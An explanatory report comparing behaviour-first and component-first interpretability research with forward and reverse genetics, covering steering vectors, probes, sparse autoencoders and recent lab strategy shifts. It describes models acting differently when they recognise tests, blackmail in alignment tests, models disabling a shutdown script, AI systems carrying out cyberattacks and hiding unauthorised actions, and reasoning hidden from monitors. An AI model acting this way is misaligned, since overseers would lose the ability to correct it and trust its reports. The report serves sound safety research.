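# Should interpretability start from behaviour or from components? The question judged against the history of genetics

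## The two starting points in genetics and in interpretability

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a model between its input and its output. The field exists because developers do not design the inner workings of a large language model. A training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared this to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed successfully without any idea how it works.

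Interpretability researchers using a behaviour-first strategy pick something the model does that matters for safety, such as deceiving a user, and search for the internal representation that causes it. Those using a component-first strategy describe the model's internal parts and build upward to an account of its behaviour. Geneticists have long faced a similar choice, since they can start from a trait and look for the gene, or start from a gene and look for the trait. Their long record of what they found and missed with each approach may help settle where interpretability should start, provided the two choices really are alike.

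### Forward and reverse genetics

A gene is the basic unit of inheritance, a stretch of DNA that carries the information for making some part of an organism, usually a protein. Scientists have long argued over the word's exact definition. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, according to *Gene*, a glossary entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). A mutation is a change in the DNA sequence. Its causes include copying errors, viral infection and exposure to mutagens, which are agents such as radiation that alter DNA (NHGRI, *Mutation*). A phenotype is an observable trait, such as eye colour or blood type. NHGRI's *Phenotype* attributes it to both the environment and the genotype, the organism's genetic make-up.

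Nagy, Perrimon and colleagues (2003), in *Tailoring the genome*, define forward genetics as starting with the phenotype and working toward the affected gene. LibreTexts' *Forward Genetics* gives the example of learning in fruit flies. To study how learning works, researchers caused random mutations in a large population of flies, then looked for individuals that could not learn to associate an odour with an electric shock. Such a fly probably carries a mutation in a gene needed for learning. Searching many mutants for a chosen effect is called a screen.

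The researchers then have to locate the mutation, and the classical method is gene mapping. When egg and sperm cells form, paired chromosomes swap segments, and two sites that are close together on a chromosome are rarely separated. So geneticists cross the mutant with animals that carry known markers and count how often the defect and each marker stay together in the offspring. They measure the distance in centimorgans. One centimorgan means a 1% chance that two sites will be separated, and in humans it corresponds to roughly a million letters of DNA, according to NHGRI's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* (2022). Once they have narrowed the search to a short region, they can read the DNA of the candidate genes there, or give the mutant a working copy of one of them and check whether the normal trait returns.

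Reverse genetics starts from a gene, usually one whose sequence is already known. The researcher alters the gene and studies what happens to the organism. Demand for this approach grew when DNA sequencing turned up thousands of suspected genes, as LibreTexts' *Forward and Reverse genetics* recounts. Nagy and colleagues describe a consortium that deleted yeast genes one at a time to build a nearly complete collection of strains, each with a short DNA "bar code" in place of a single gene. To study a particular gene, researchers can grow the strain that lacks it, under heat or in the presence of a drug, and see what goes wrong. They can also grow many strains in one mixture and use the bar codes to identify which ones grew more slowly. An organism with one disabled gene is called a knockout, and a collection like this one is a knockout library.

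The two approaches can share tools. Geneticists sometimes use a mutagen to cause random mutations in worms, as in a forward screen, but then examine the DNA and keep the worms in which one particular gene has changed. Nagy and colleagues count this as reverse genetics because the researcher starts from the gene.

### What a researcher can see and change in a language model

A language model is a network of simple computing units in successive layers. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers that training produced, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. *The Story So Far* points out that anyone who has the model on a computer can see all the neurons and connections, and which neurons become active when the model answers a question.

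Interpreting the numbers is harder. The obvious thing to study is the neuron, a single hidden unit in one of the network's feed-forward layers, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks overlap concepts to store more of them than they have neurons. Many researchers therefore prefer to study features. The activations at a layer can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a feature is a direction or pattern in that space that represents one recognisable concept.

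To find features in bulk, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each set of activations *x* as a weighted sum of entries from a learned list:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here each *d* is a feature, and each *a* is how strongly that feature is present. Training pushes almost all the *a*'s to zero for any given input. The list of *d*'s is called a feature dictionary. *Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI system for running interpretability experiments, reports that training the dictionary takes most of the resources and examining the features afterwards takes few.

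A researcher who already has a property in mind can instead use a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read the property from activations. For example, one might record the activations for a thousand true and a thousand false statements and fit a classifier that separates the two groups. If it also works on statements that were not used to fit it, the activations carry information about truth. To find out whether the model uses that information, the researcher has to intervene in the computation.

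Steering is one way to interfere with a model. As the model runs, the researcher changes its activations *h* to *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a direction called a steering vector and α sets the strength. A negative α subtracts the direction. One simple way to get *v* is to average the activations over texts high in some concept and subtract the average over texts low in it.

Ablation removes or neutralises a part to see what changes. The researcher does this by overwriting the part's activation with another value. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) cautions that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for the model. Alternatives include the part's average activation over a set of inputs (mean ablation) and its activation on a different input (resample ablation). The choice matters because a crude replacement can put the network into a state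 it would never reach by itself, and the researcher may then mistake the general disruption for the loss of a specific function.

Ablating components together can also mislead. If two components push the output in opposite directions with equal force, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both look unimportant even though removing either one alone would change it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), a component-first project that splits the model's weights into pieces, therefore sets a stricter standard. Ideally, for any given input, ablating any combination of the supposedly unimportant pieces should leave the output unchanged.

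### How the terms correspond

Interpretability researchers already borrow some vocabulary from genetics. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, gives "knockout" as another name for ablation, and *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) uses the word for replacing selected activations with zero or an average. The table pairs the two fields' other terms and notes where each pairing is weak.

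| Genetics | Interpretability | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Component (a neuron, a feature, a piece of the weights) | Biologists dispute the edges of the concept but can point to a stretch of DNA. Interpretability researchers must first choose a unit, and different methods give different lists of parts. |
| Mutation | Ablation | A mutation alters the DNA itself and can pass to offspring. Most ablations overwrite activations during a single run and leave the weights as they were. |
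| Trait (phenotype) | Behaviour | Both depend on circumstances as well as on inner make-up, but a model's behaviour can change with one sentence of the prompt. |
| Gene mapping | Localisation (finding which components produce a behaviour) | Mapping depends on breeding and on counting offspring. Models do not breed, but researchers can read every activation directly. |
| Knockout library | Feature dictionary | Every strain in the library already lacks a gene. A dictionary is only a list of parts until someone ablates them one by one. |

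The largest mismatch is in forward genetics, where a fly geneticist makes mutants but behaviour-first researchers usually leave the model unchanged and vary the prompt. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical procedure, called linear artificial tomography. To find the representation of a function such as honesty, researchers write one prompt that requires the model to exercise the function and a matching one that does not. They record the same unmodified model's activations on both prompts and fit a linear model to the recordings, usually by finding the direction along which the recordings vary most.

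This is more like an association study, in which geneticists compare people who already differ in some trait and look for DNA variants that are more common in those who have it. Such a study can pick up a variant that merely accompanies the real cause, and prompt contrasts carry the same risk. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of their runs may perform much worse than average. They trace this to small samples of text that happened to share a superficial feature, which the method captured along with or instead of the intended concept.

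Once a fly geneticist has shown that a defect is heritable, they know that a change in the DNA caused it, but they still have to find where that change is. A researcher who contrasts prompts starts with a location, a direction at a certain layer, and has to find out whether it causes anything. Steering and ablation can test this. A forward screen followed by mapping establishes both the cause and its location, so a behaviour-first study that stops at a probe has done only part of the equivalent work.

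Even the association study is an imperfect match, since its subjects differ in their genes while the prompts all go to the same model. *Model Medicine* (2026) treats a model's weights as its genotype and its instructions and deployment context as its environment. On that reading, a prompt contrast compares one organism in two environments. A closer equivalent of the mutant screen would be to damage many parts of a model and keep the cases where a chosen behaviour changes.

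### Where research starts and how much it tries to explain

Arguments about the two strategies often merge two separate questions. One is whether researchers start from a behaviour or from the parts, and the other is whether they seek a full account of the mechanism or an explanation complete enough to be useful for some purpose. In the forum dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic opens by describing the target of the criticism as "bottom-up or substantial reverse engineering style interp", as though the two phrases referred to the same work. Zou and colleagues do something similar in a table of what is associated with "bottom-up" and "top-down". Their bottom-up column combines a direction of work (putting small mechanisms together to solve a larger problem), a unit of analysis (neurons and circuits) and a kind of explanation (mechanistic). Their top-down column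 combines the opposite direction with representations and functional explanation.

These properties don't always occur together, as one of the best-known results in the field shows. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Zou and colleagues cite this work as an example of mechanistic interpretability, which they call bottom-up. Yet the researchers chose the task first and then looked for the parts responsible, as a forward geneticist would. They did share component-first researchers' aim of explaining how the computation runs.

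Conversely, a researcher can start from components and stop at something useful. They might build a feature dictionary with no behaviour in mind, notice a feature that seems to track deception, and use it as an alarm without learning how the model computes it. Geneticists have the same choice. After mapping a disease to a gene, they may stop because the location is enough for a diagnostic test, or they may spend years working out what the protein does.

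The distinction between these questions matters when interpreting the recent changes of strategy at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because a laboratory can give up on full explanation without changing where it starts. Similarly, if tracing a whole circuit proves slow, that counts against seeking a full explanation, but it counts against starting from components only if the work started there.

### Earlier comparisons with the life sciences

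Interpretability researchers have long looked to other sciences, most often neuroscience, as a guide for their own. Naomi Saphra, whom Quanta Magazine (2025) profiled as a dissenter, prefers evolutionary biology. *Model Medicine* comes closer to the subject of this report because it uses the concepts of genotype and phenotype, but it uses them to explain how a model and its instructions jointly produce behaviour, not where an investigator should begin. The detailed comparison between the two interpretability strategies and forward and reverse genetics, including the table above, is original to this report and must be judged by how well the particulars match. Two earlier works come closest to it.

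Zou and colleagues take their contrast between top-down and bottom-up interpretability from cognitive neuroscience, where David Barack and John Krakauer distinguish two views of cognition. The Sherringtonian view holds that cognition results from connections between specific neurons in circuits. The Hopfieldian view explains cognition in terms of representational spaces, which are implemented by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues place mechanistic interpretability with the first view and their own method with the second. They argue that the first has explained simple mechanisms well but has struggled with complex phenomena. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the Hopfieldian view has displaced the older Sherringtonian view in much of neuroscience.

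In the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Zou (2024) compared the top-down method to a brain scan and defended it with an example from physics. A gas consists of an enormous number of particles in chaotic motion, but a short equation linking pressure, volume and temperature predicts its state without reference to individual particles. Zou hopes for similar regularities in neural networks. The example shows that a complex system can have such regularities, but it gives less help in finding them, because physicists can explain from statistical mechanics why those few quantities suffice for a gas, and nobody has a comparable theory for language models. Zou does not reject the bottom-up method, and said that combining the two could be interesting.

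This contrast only partly overlaps with the one between forward and reverse genetics. Zou and colleagues are mainly concerned with the right unit of analysis, whereas geneticists distinguish their two approaches by the order of investigation. For example, a feature in a feature dictionary is typically a pattern across many neurons, which puts it near the Hopfieldian side, but a researcher who catalogues features before choosing any behaviour is starting from components.

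In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Kästner and Crook propose that researchers study sufficiently complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, using discovery strategies from the life sciences. Researchers would break a phenomenon down into sub-functions (decomposition), assign each sub-function to a part of the system (localisation), test the assignments by experimental manipulation, and rebuild the system from its parts to check the account (recomposition).

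Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families according to the images that activated them most, and one family seemed to respond to curves. They then traced the connections back toward the input and found that detectors of simple edges feed detectors of lines, which feed detectors of curves. The neurons might still have been responding to particular curved objects, so the researchers tested them on artificial curves and found that neither fill nor colour made a difference. Finally, they set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand to the same design, and it responded to images much as the original did. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm can be described in a few English sentences.

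Kästner and Crook do not ask whether behaviour or components should come first, and their material supports both starting points. Decomposition as they define it begins with a phenomenon to explain, while Olah's team began by cataloguing neurons. They also think that explaining a model can be useful without accounting for every parameter, and that fairly abstract descriptions are often enough.

They also consider the objection that biology is a doubtful guide because biologists do not fully understand living systems either. They answer that AI researchers have far better access than any biologist, since they know the architecture, the training data and every learned weight, and can carry out any intervention they can think of and observe all its effects. This answer also applies to Zou's use of neuroscience. If the study of individual neurons and circuits fell short in brains partly because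 neuroscientists could record from so few cells at once, its difficulties there are weaker evidence of how it will fare in a network where every unit can be inspected.

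## The case for starting from behaviour

Two laboratories that spent years studying the components of models have recently changed course. In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. A year later Anthropic announced a similar shift. Both teams now choose projects mainly for their value to safety, so they often start from a model's behaviour.

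Genetics shows the attraction of starting from behaviour. A researcher who starts with a fly that cannot learn already knows that the gene they are looking for has something to do with learning, whereas one who starts with a gene may disable it and see nothing of interest.

### Google DeepMind's argument for proxy tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) reason backward from the goal that things go well when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They want their research to pay off within about ten years, and they particularly value work that would help if AGI came in two to five years.

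The systems the team worries about do not exist yet, so nobody can try a method on them. The team therefore picks an intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star, and then a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models to track progress toward that goal. If the goal is to stop future models from acting differently during tests, the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it. To judge a proxy, researchers should ask whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

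The team's emphasis on tasks grew out of its disappointing work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had judged the autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered. Perfect reconstruction seemed unattainable, and nobody knew how much error was tolerable or what a slight reduction in error would allow a researcher to do. The team learned far more by testing the autoencoders on tasks. They performed poorly on several, and the team then cut back its work on them.

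A component-first researcher could accept all of this and test their catalogue of parts on useful tasks. Nanda and colleagues would welcome that, since they think ambitious reverse engineering should face the same tests as everything else. But they doubt it will pass, for three reasons. Feature dictionaries still leave a significant part of the activations unexplained. When researchers ablate one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment misleads them about what the part does. Modern models also generate long stretches of text and call outside tools as they work, which makes the algorithm researchers have to explain much more complicated.

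There is also more behaviour worth studying now. Before 2025, researchers had observed only minor cases of evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that it is being tested. They can also train a chosen flaw into a model, so that they know what the flaw is before they study it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the flies and worms used in biology.

Nanda and colleagues recommend that once researchers have a task, they try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, fitting a probe or steering the model. Another simple method is to force the model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and see how it continues. They recommend building something more complicated only when these methods fail.

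They let a researcher explore freely out of curiosity for a set period, ideally about two weeks. The researcher must then look for a task on which the new insight makes a difference. If there is none, the researcher should usually drop the project, but may extend the period once, with another fixed limit.

A project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, is an example of starting from behaviour. To find out what a language model learns when developers train it to reason at length, they compared the predictions of a model with and without this training, word by word. They found few large differences, many of them at the start of sentences in which the model backtracks, such as those beginning with "Wait". Given the "Wait", the original model could continue reasonably well. Perhaps it could already backtrack and was only bad at picking when to do it. To test this,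 they had the original model write while the reasoning model signalled when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The team has not entirely given up cataloguing components, and it still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando started with a behaviour, hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. They used sparse autoencoders to list the model's components and unexpectedly found features that seemed to indicate whether the model had any information about the person or thing in question. By steering with these features, they could make a model make up facts where it would otherwise have answered "I don't know", or give that answer to easy questions.

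### From contrasting prompts to a steering vector

The most common behaviour-first method needs only recordings from the model and some arithmetic. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), for example, Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated nearly every step and applied the method to character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

To begin the procedure, a language model takes a short description of the trait and writes pairs of standing instructions, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, along with questions likely to bring it out. The model under study answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction. Another model scores the answers, and the researchers keep those that clearly show or lack the trait as intended.

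Next, they average the activations *h* at a chosen layer over each set of answers and subtract:

*v* = mean(*h* with the trait) − mean(*h* without it)

Both sets of answers address the same questions in the same language, so what they share largely cancels, leaving what differs consistently between them. The researchers hope this difference is the trait, but if the sycophantic answers also tend to be longer or more cheerful, *v* will partly represent length or cheerfulness.

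In a made-up example with two dimensions instead of thousands, suppose the average activation is (5, 2) with the trait and (1, 2) without it. Then *v* = (4, 0), where the second coordinate is zero because its average is the same in both sets.

To use *v* as a probe, the researcher measures how far a new activation extends in that direction:

score = (*h* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖

Here *h* · *v* is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*. In the example, an activation of (4, 7) scores 4. The two averages score 5 and 1, so a simple probe with its threshold halfway between them, at 3, would classify this activation as showing the trait. The researcher should check the probe on prompts that were not used to make *v*. Chen and colleagues measured the score at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer, and found that it correlated with how strongly the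 answer showed the trait.

The last step is to steer with *v*. At a strength of α = −1, the activation (4, 7) becomes (0, 7), which lowers the trait score from 4 to 0 and leaves the other coordinate unchanged. If *v* represents something the model uses, adding it should produce sycophancy on ordinary prompts and subtracting it should reduce sycophancy. Chen and colleagues found effects in both directions, though strong steering also damaged the models' general abilities. They had more success with a counterintuitive method, adding the vector during further training on flawed data. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training put less pressure on the weights to produce it, and the model kept more of its original character once the researchers removed the vector.

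A researcher can do all this without learning how the model computes the trait or which neurons contribute to it. Nanda and colleagues see this as part of the method's appeal, provided the vector works, though it is the main failing for those who want a complete mechanism.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 in alignment tests

Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Alignment tests measure how often a model misbehaves when given the chance, for instance by blackmailing someone. On Anthropic's existing tests, Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. But they report that the model had become much better at recognising tests, and that when it recognised one, it deliberately chose the most ethical action.

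When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it, despite years of work on them.

More realistic tests are difficult to write because the model can detect text written by a language model, which rules out most of the easy ways to produce them. Steering avoids this problem by changing how the model represents the situation instead of changing the situation itself.

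Nanda and colleagues consider today's alignment tests highly contrived, so the 8% does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. They also say that evaluation awareness was only partly suppressed. Another possible explanation they raise is that the vector might contain some concept related to misalignment and have caused the bad behaviour directly. They doubt this happened but think it is important to check.

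That check is especially important because the choice of vector affected the result. Many vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it any more likely to blackmail, perhaps because they suppressed only the remark and the model still recognised the test. But a researcher who kept trying vectors until one produced blackmail could end up with one that simply makes the model behave worse. The researcher could find out by applying the same vector in ordinary tasks where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If misbehaviour rises there too, the vector is doing more than stopping the model from recognising the test. Even without that experiment, the model's recognition of the tests was reason enough to distrust the 0% result.

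Cases like the audit favour starting from behaviour. Anthropic had a model to release and a test it could no longer rely on, and a crude direction in the activations was enough to expose the problem. The team didn't need a full account of how Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests, though one would have been more informative.

### A model that resisted shutdown

In another investigation, Nanda and colleagues did not need to look inside the model. The model works through mathematics problems in a computer terminal, using a command to request each new one. Before it finishes, it learns that its next request will trigger a shutdown. The terminal also contains the shutdown script, which models sometimes disable. Some did so even when the prompt explicitly asked them to allow the shutdown.

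Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour looked like self-preservation, and the team wanted to know whether it was. Most internal methods take a lot of compute on a model that large, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. They concluded that the model was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and sometimes gave priority to the problems. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

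The experiment is persuasive because the explanation came with a prediction that could have failed. It shows that the conflict between instructions was necessary for the resistance, at least in this setting. It gives less evidence about why the model sometimes put the problems first, and the explanation may not hold for other models. Palisade Research, which also studies shutdown resistance, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. Nanda and colleagues suspect that models specialised for programming treat the shutdown script as another coding puzzle, but without access to those models' internals, they could not check.

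They used to believe that methods that look inside a model were inherently more rigorous than those that study its outputs, but no longer do. Either kind can mislead, and they put more trust in attempts to falsify an explanation and in agreement between different sorts of evidence.

### Anthropic's reasons for changing priorities

The shutdown investigation worked because the model wrote down what it was doing. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey expects written reasoning to become less dependable, because models may do more of their reasoning internally as they improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore wants monitors that read activations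 directly. Anthropic already has some tools for this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that translates activations into text. The tool showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without saying so.

The two laboratories' arguments diverge here. Google DeepMind recommends trying simple methods first, including reading the chain of thought, but that method becomes less useful if models stop writing down what matters. This alone is a reason to study the inside of models, but it doesn't settle whether to start from behaviour or from components. A good catalogue of components might also reveal unwritten reasoning, including kinds nobody thought to build a probe for.

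Lindsey's other main reason more clearly favours starting from behaviour. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. After such an incident, developers need to find the cause and explain it in terms the public can understand. The explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which details of the situation influenced it. These investigations must start from the behaviour, because it has already happened.

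Lindsey describes Anthropic's earlier programme as starting from components and aiming at a full understanding of the model. The team now favours research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has kept some basic science, including work on how training shapes models' later behaviour, though it now describes models at several levels of abstraction. Like Google DeepMind, Anthropic has changed both where it starts and how much it tries to explain.

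### Whether a short explanation exists

Both teams treat complete reverse engineering as too distant to rely on. Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect it may be impossible. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point out that researchers want a description of a model that is both highly detailed and short enough for a person to grasp. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes. An explanation that someone could hold in mind would be about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph captured what the model does, a vastly smaller model should be able to do the same job.

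Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. Researchers can shorten an explanation by keeping only a model's main features, but then they lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott, like Zou, would start with large-scale patterns, and they recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop with Zou and colleagues.

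This is a good argument against a short and complete explanation of a whole model. But an explanation longer than a paragraph can still be useful. Biologists don't remember all of cell biology, and they look up the part they need. Some parts of a network also compress very well, as Olah and colleagues found with their curve-detecting circuit. Hendrycks and Hiscott observe that models often keep much of their behaviour after losing entire layers. They take this as evidence that individual components reveal little, but it also suggests that the size of the file overstates how much there is to explain, at least for common behaviour.

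Their point about unusual cases applies to their preferred method too. A steering vector compresses a behaviour even more than a circuit diagram does, and a researcher with one direction for deception can't be sure that a strange new form of deception will show up along it. Nanda and colleagues accept a limit like this. They picture a network as some legible structure that drives the main features of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and they are willing to ignore the tail or find ways to limit its harm.

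Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's track record, including a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers looked for the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that carried out one task. The search took months of intensive work, and the parts they found performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. But the researchers chose the task before looking for the parts, so their difficulties are little evidence against starting from components.

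A weaker version of the argument survives, and it still supports starting from behaviour. If researchers can explain only part of a model, they need a way to choose which part, and a behaviour that threatens safety is a sensible basis for that choice.

### Objections to working from proxy tasks

A method can succeed at a proxy task without achieving the goal the task stands for. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only catches models that openly tell themselves to lie. It would score very well on a benchmark made up of such cases but miss a model that deceived people strategically. They see a milder version of the problem in an experiment they admire, by Marks and colleagues, in which investigators tried to discover a goal that other researchers had trained into a model. The investigators had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so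 part of the challenge was just a sophisticated search.

Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers keep trying to break their own results, test them on different data, and change the proxy task when it no longer tracks the goal. This helps when researchers can see the gap between the task and the goal. But when the goal concerns systems that do not exist yet, they have to guess whether the task still resembles it.

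Some researchers also worry that trying to improve a score will crowd out the attempt to understand models. Nanda and colleagues answer that a task can itself test understanding. Examples include finding a model's hidden goal, or predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving and then trying it. They insist that the test involve more than interpretability's own concepts. For example, a feature whose top examples suggest evaluation awareness is weaker evidence than a vector, made from evaluation-related prompts, that changes how often the model blackmails.

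Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey, whose team did the Sonnet 4.5 work, finds objective tasks useful for validating a result at the end of a project but not particularly helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much. His team prefers to take an interesting question or behaviour and try things until it makes sense. The Sonnet 4.5 result began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward treating its situation as real use. Treating the rate of blackmail as a score to maximise would have ruined the measurement.

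Another project, led by Christina Lu, began as an attempt to understand the "Assistant" character that a chatbot presents to users. The team worked for a month or two without a definite goal before noticing that the direction along which its recordings varied most seemed to represent that character. That gave the team its first concrete question, whether keeping the model at a high value along that direction would make it harder to manipulate without reducing its abilities. A two-week limit might have ended the project before it found anything.

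Nanda and colleagues reply that Lindsey's team is unusual because it has excellent judgement about what to pursue and is often among the first to examine a new frontier model, so almost any exploration may turn up something. They argue that most researchers lack these advantages and need more protection against wasting months. That is plausible, but it also limits how much anyone can learn from the team's successes, and people rarely cite exploratory projects that found nothing after two months.

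A broader objection is that the most important discoveries may come from people who are not trying to be useful. One commenter on the post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before working out the theory, and then to consider only plans that would produce results within ten years. The commenter thought such reasoning steers people away from deep scientific contributions. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. Leo Gao defended the more ambitious programme in a reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, four days after the original post.

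Nanda and colleagues concede that the objection "might be true" and that, in a strict sense, they are giving up on complete reverse engineering. They believe curiosity already attracts more people to basic science than the value of that work justifies, so the next researcher to join the field will probably do more good by working on a concrete safety problem. They admit it is hard to tell how many people are really attempting full reverse engineering, and members of their own team disagree about how much of the team's effort should go to curiosity-driven work.

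## The case for starting from components

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, thinks the field should keep trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. His reply to Google DeepMind, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), gives his personal view, not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

Gao mainly defends a goal, but the goal is also a reason to start from components. Researchers who study only the behaviours they already worry about will leave most of a model unexamined, and they may miss something important there.

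### Why Gao wants full understanding

Gao compares mechanistic understanding to using a debugger. Programmers often look for a fault by adding print statements, which display a value while the program runs. Each one gives a little information, and it is easy to piece together a misleading picture from them. With a debugger, the programmer can inspect the program's state directly and may discover several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding helps most when outward behaviour fits several hypotheses, for example when a model may be scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

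The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports part of this argument. Anthropic had to look inside the model to find out how far to trust the model's perfect score, though a steering vector was enough. It is still unclear whether the vector caused the bad behaviour directly, and an account of how the model uses the vector's direction could settle that.

Gao also argues that understanding is more likely to hold up in future systems, which he expects to be very different from today's. He compares a safety method that works for unknown reasons to software that someone fixed by toggling settings until it ran. Nobody can predict when such a fix will fail. Researchers who know why a method works have a better idea of which changes would break it. Gao says that many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

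A commenter on Gao's post added that training a model against a signal, such as a probe for deception, rewards the model for hiding whatever the probe detects. Developers who understood what was causing the problem could correct the cause instead.

### Two measures of progress

Google DeepMind's team could not tell how much its rising scores for sparse autoencoders mattered. Gao replies that researchers can measure progress toward understanding even though nobody has a watertight definition of it, and he proposes two kinds of measure.

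To measure feature quality, researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, use only the explanation to predict the feature's activations, and replace the real values with the predictions in the running model. If the model performs as well as before, the explanation has captured what matters about the feature.

Researchers test a circuit's faithfulness by checking whether a behaviour survives when they ablate everything outside the circuit (sufficiency) and fails when they ablate the circuit itself (necessity). Gao would like them to use a stricter test, causal scrubbing, in which they swap activations between inputs wherever their explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

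Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests that Gao and others can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones and tighten them over time. This weakens the incentive to use stricter tests, because a circuit that passes one may look no more impressive than an older circuit that passed an easier test. Gao thinks the field should value rigour more.

### Why researchers turned from neurons to features

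Before anyone can explain a model's parts, they have to decide what the parts are. Neurons were the obvious choice, and Olah's team had explained many of them in the image classifier InceptionV1. But some neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. The most famous responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The explainer *what are polysemantic neurons* describes how researchers looked for a common theme. If the neuron detected sleekness, for example, images generated to activate it strongly should also have included snakes or ferrets, but they showed only cats and cars.

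Neurons in language models looked harder to explain. In 2023 OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or about 1.7%, according to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. A layer with two neurons has only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three concepts if they point in directions 120 degrees apart:

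*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose only the first concept is present, so that the activations are (1, 0). Measuring along each direction gives 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for the other two. If the network ignores negative values, it recovers the right answer. When the first two concepts occur together, the measurement for each is 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well if most concepts are absent most of the time. With thousands of neurons, a network can fit in far more directions with much less overlap. But the first neuron in the example changes its activation for all three concepts, so anyone studying only that neuron would find it confusing.

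On this view, researchers should study the directions, and the problem is to find them. A sparse autoencoder learns them without anyone naming a concept in advance. It turns the activations *x* into feature strengths *a*, and uses these to build a reconstruction *x̂* from its dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*a*₁| + |*a*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ|)

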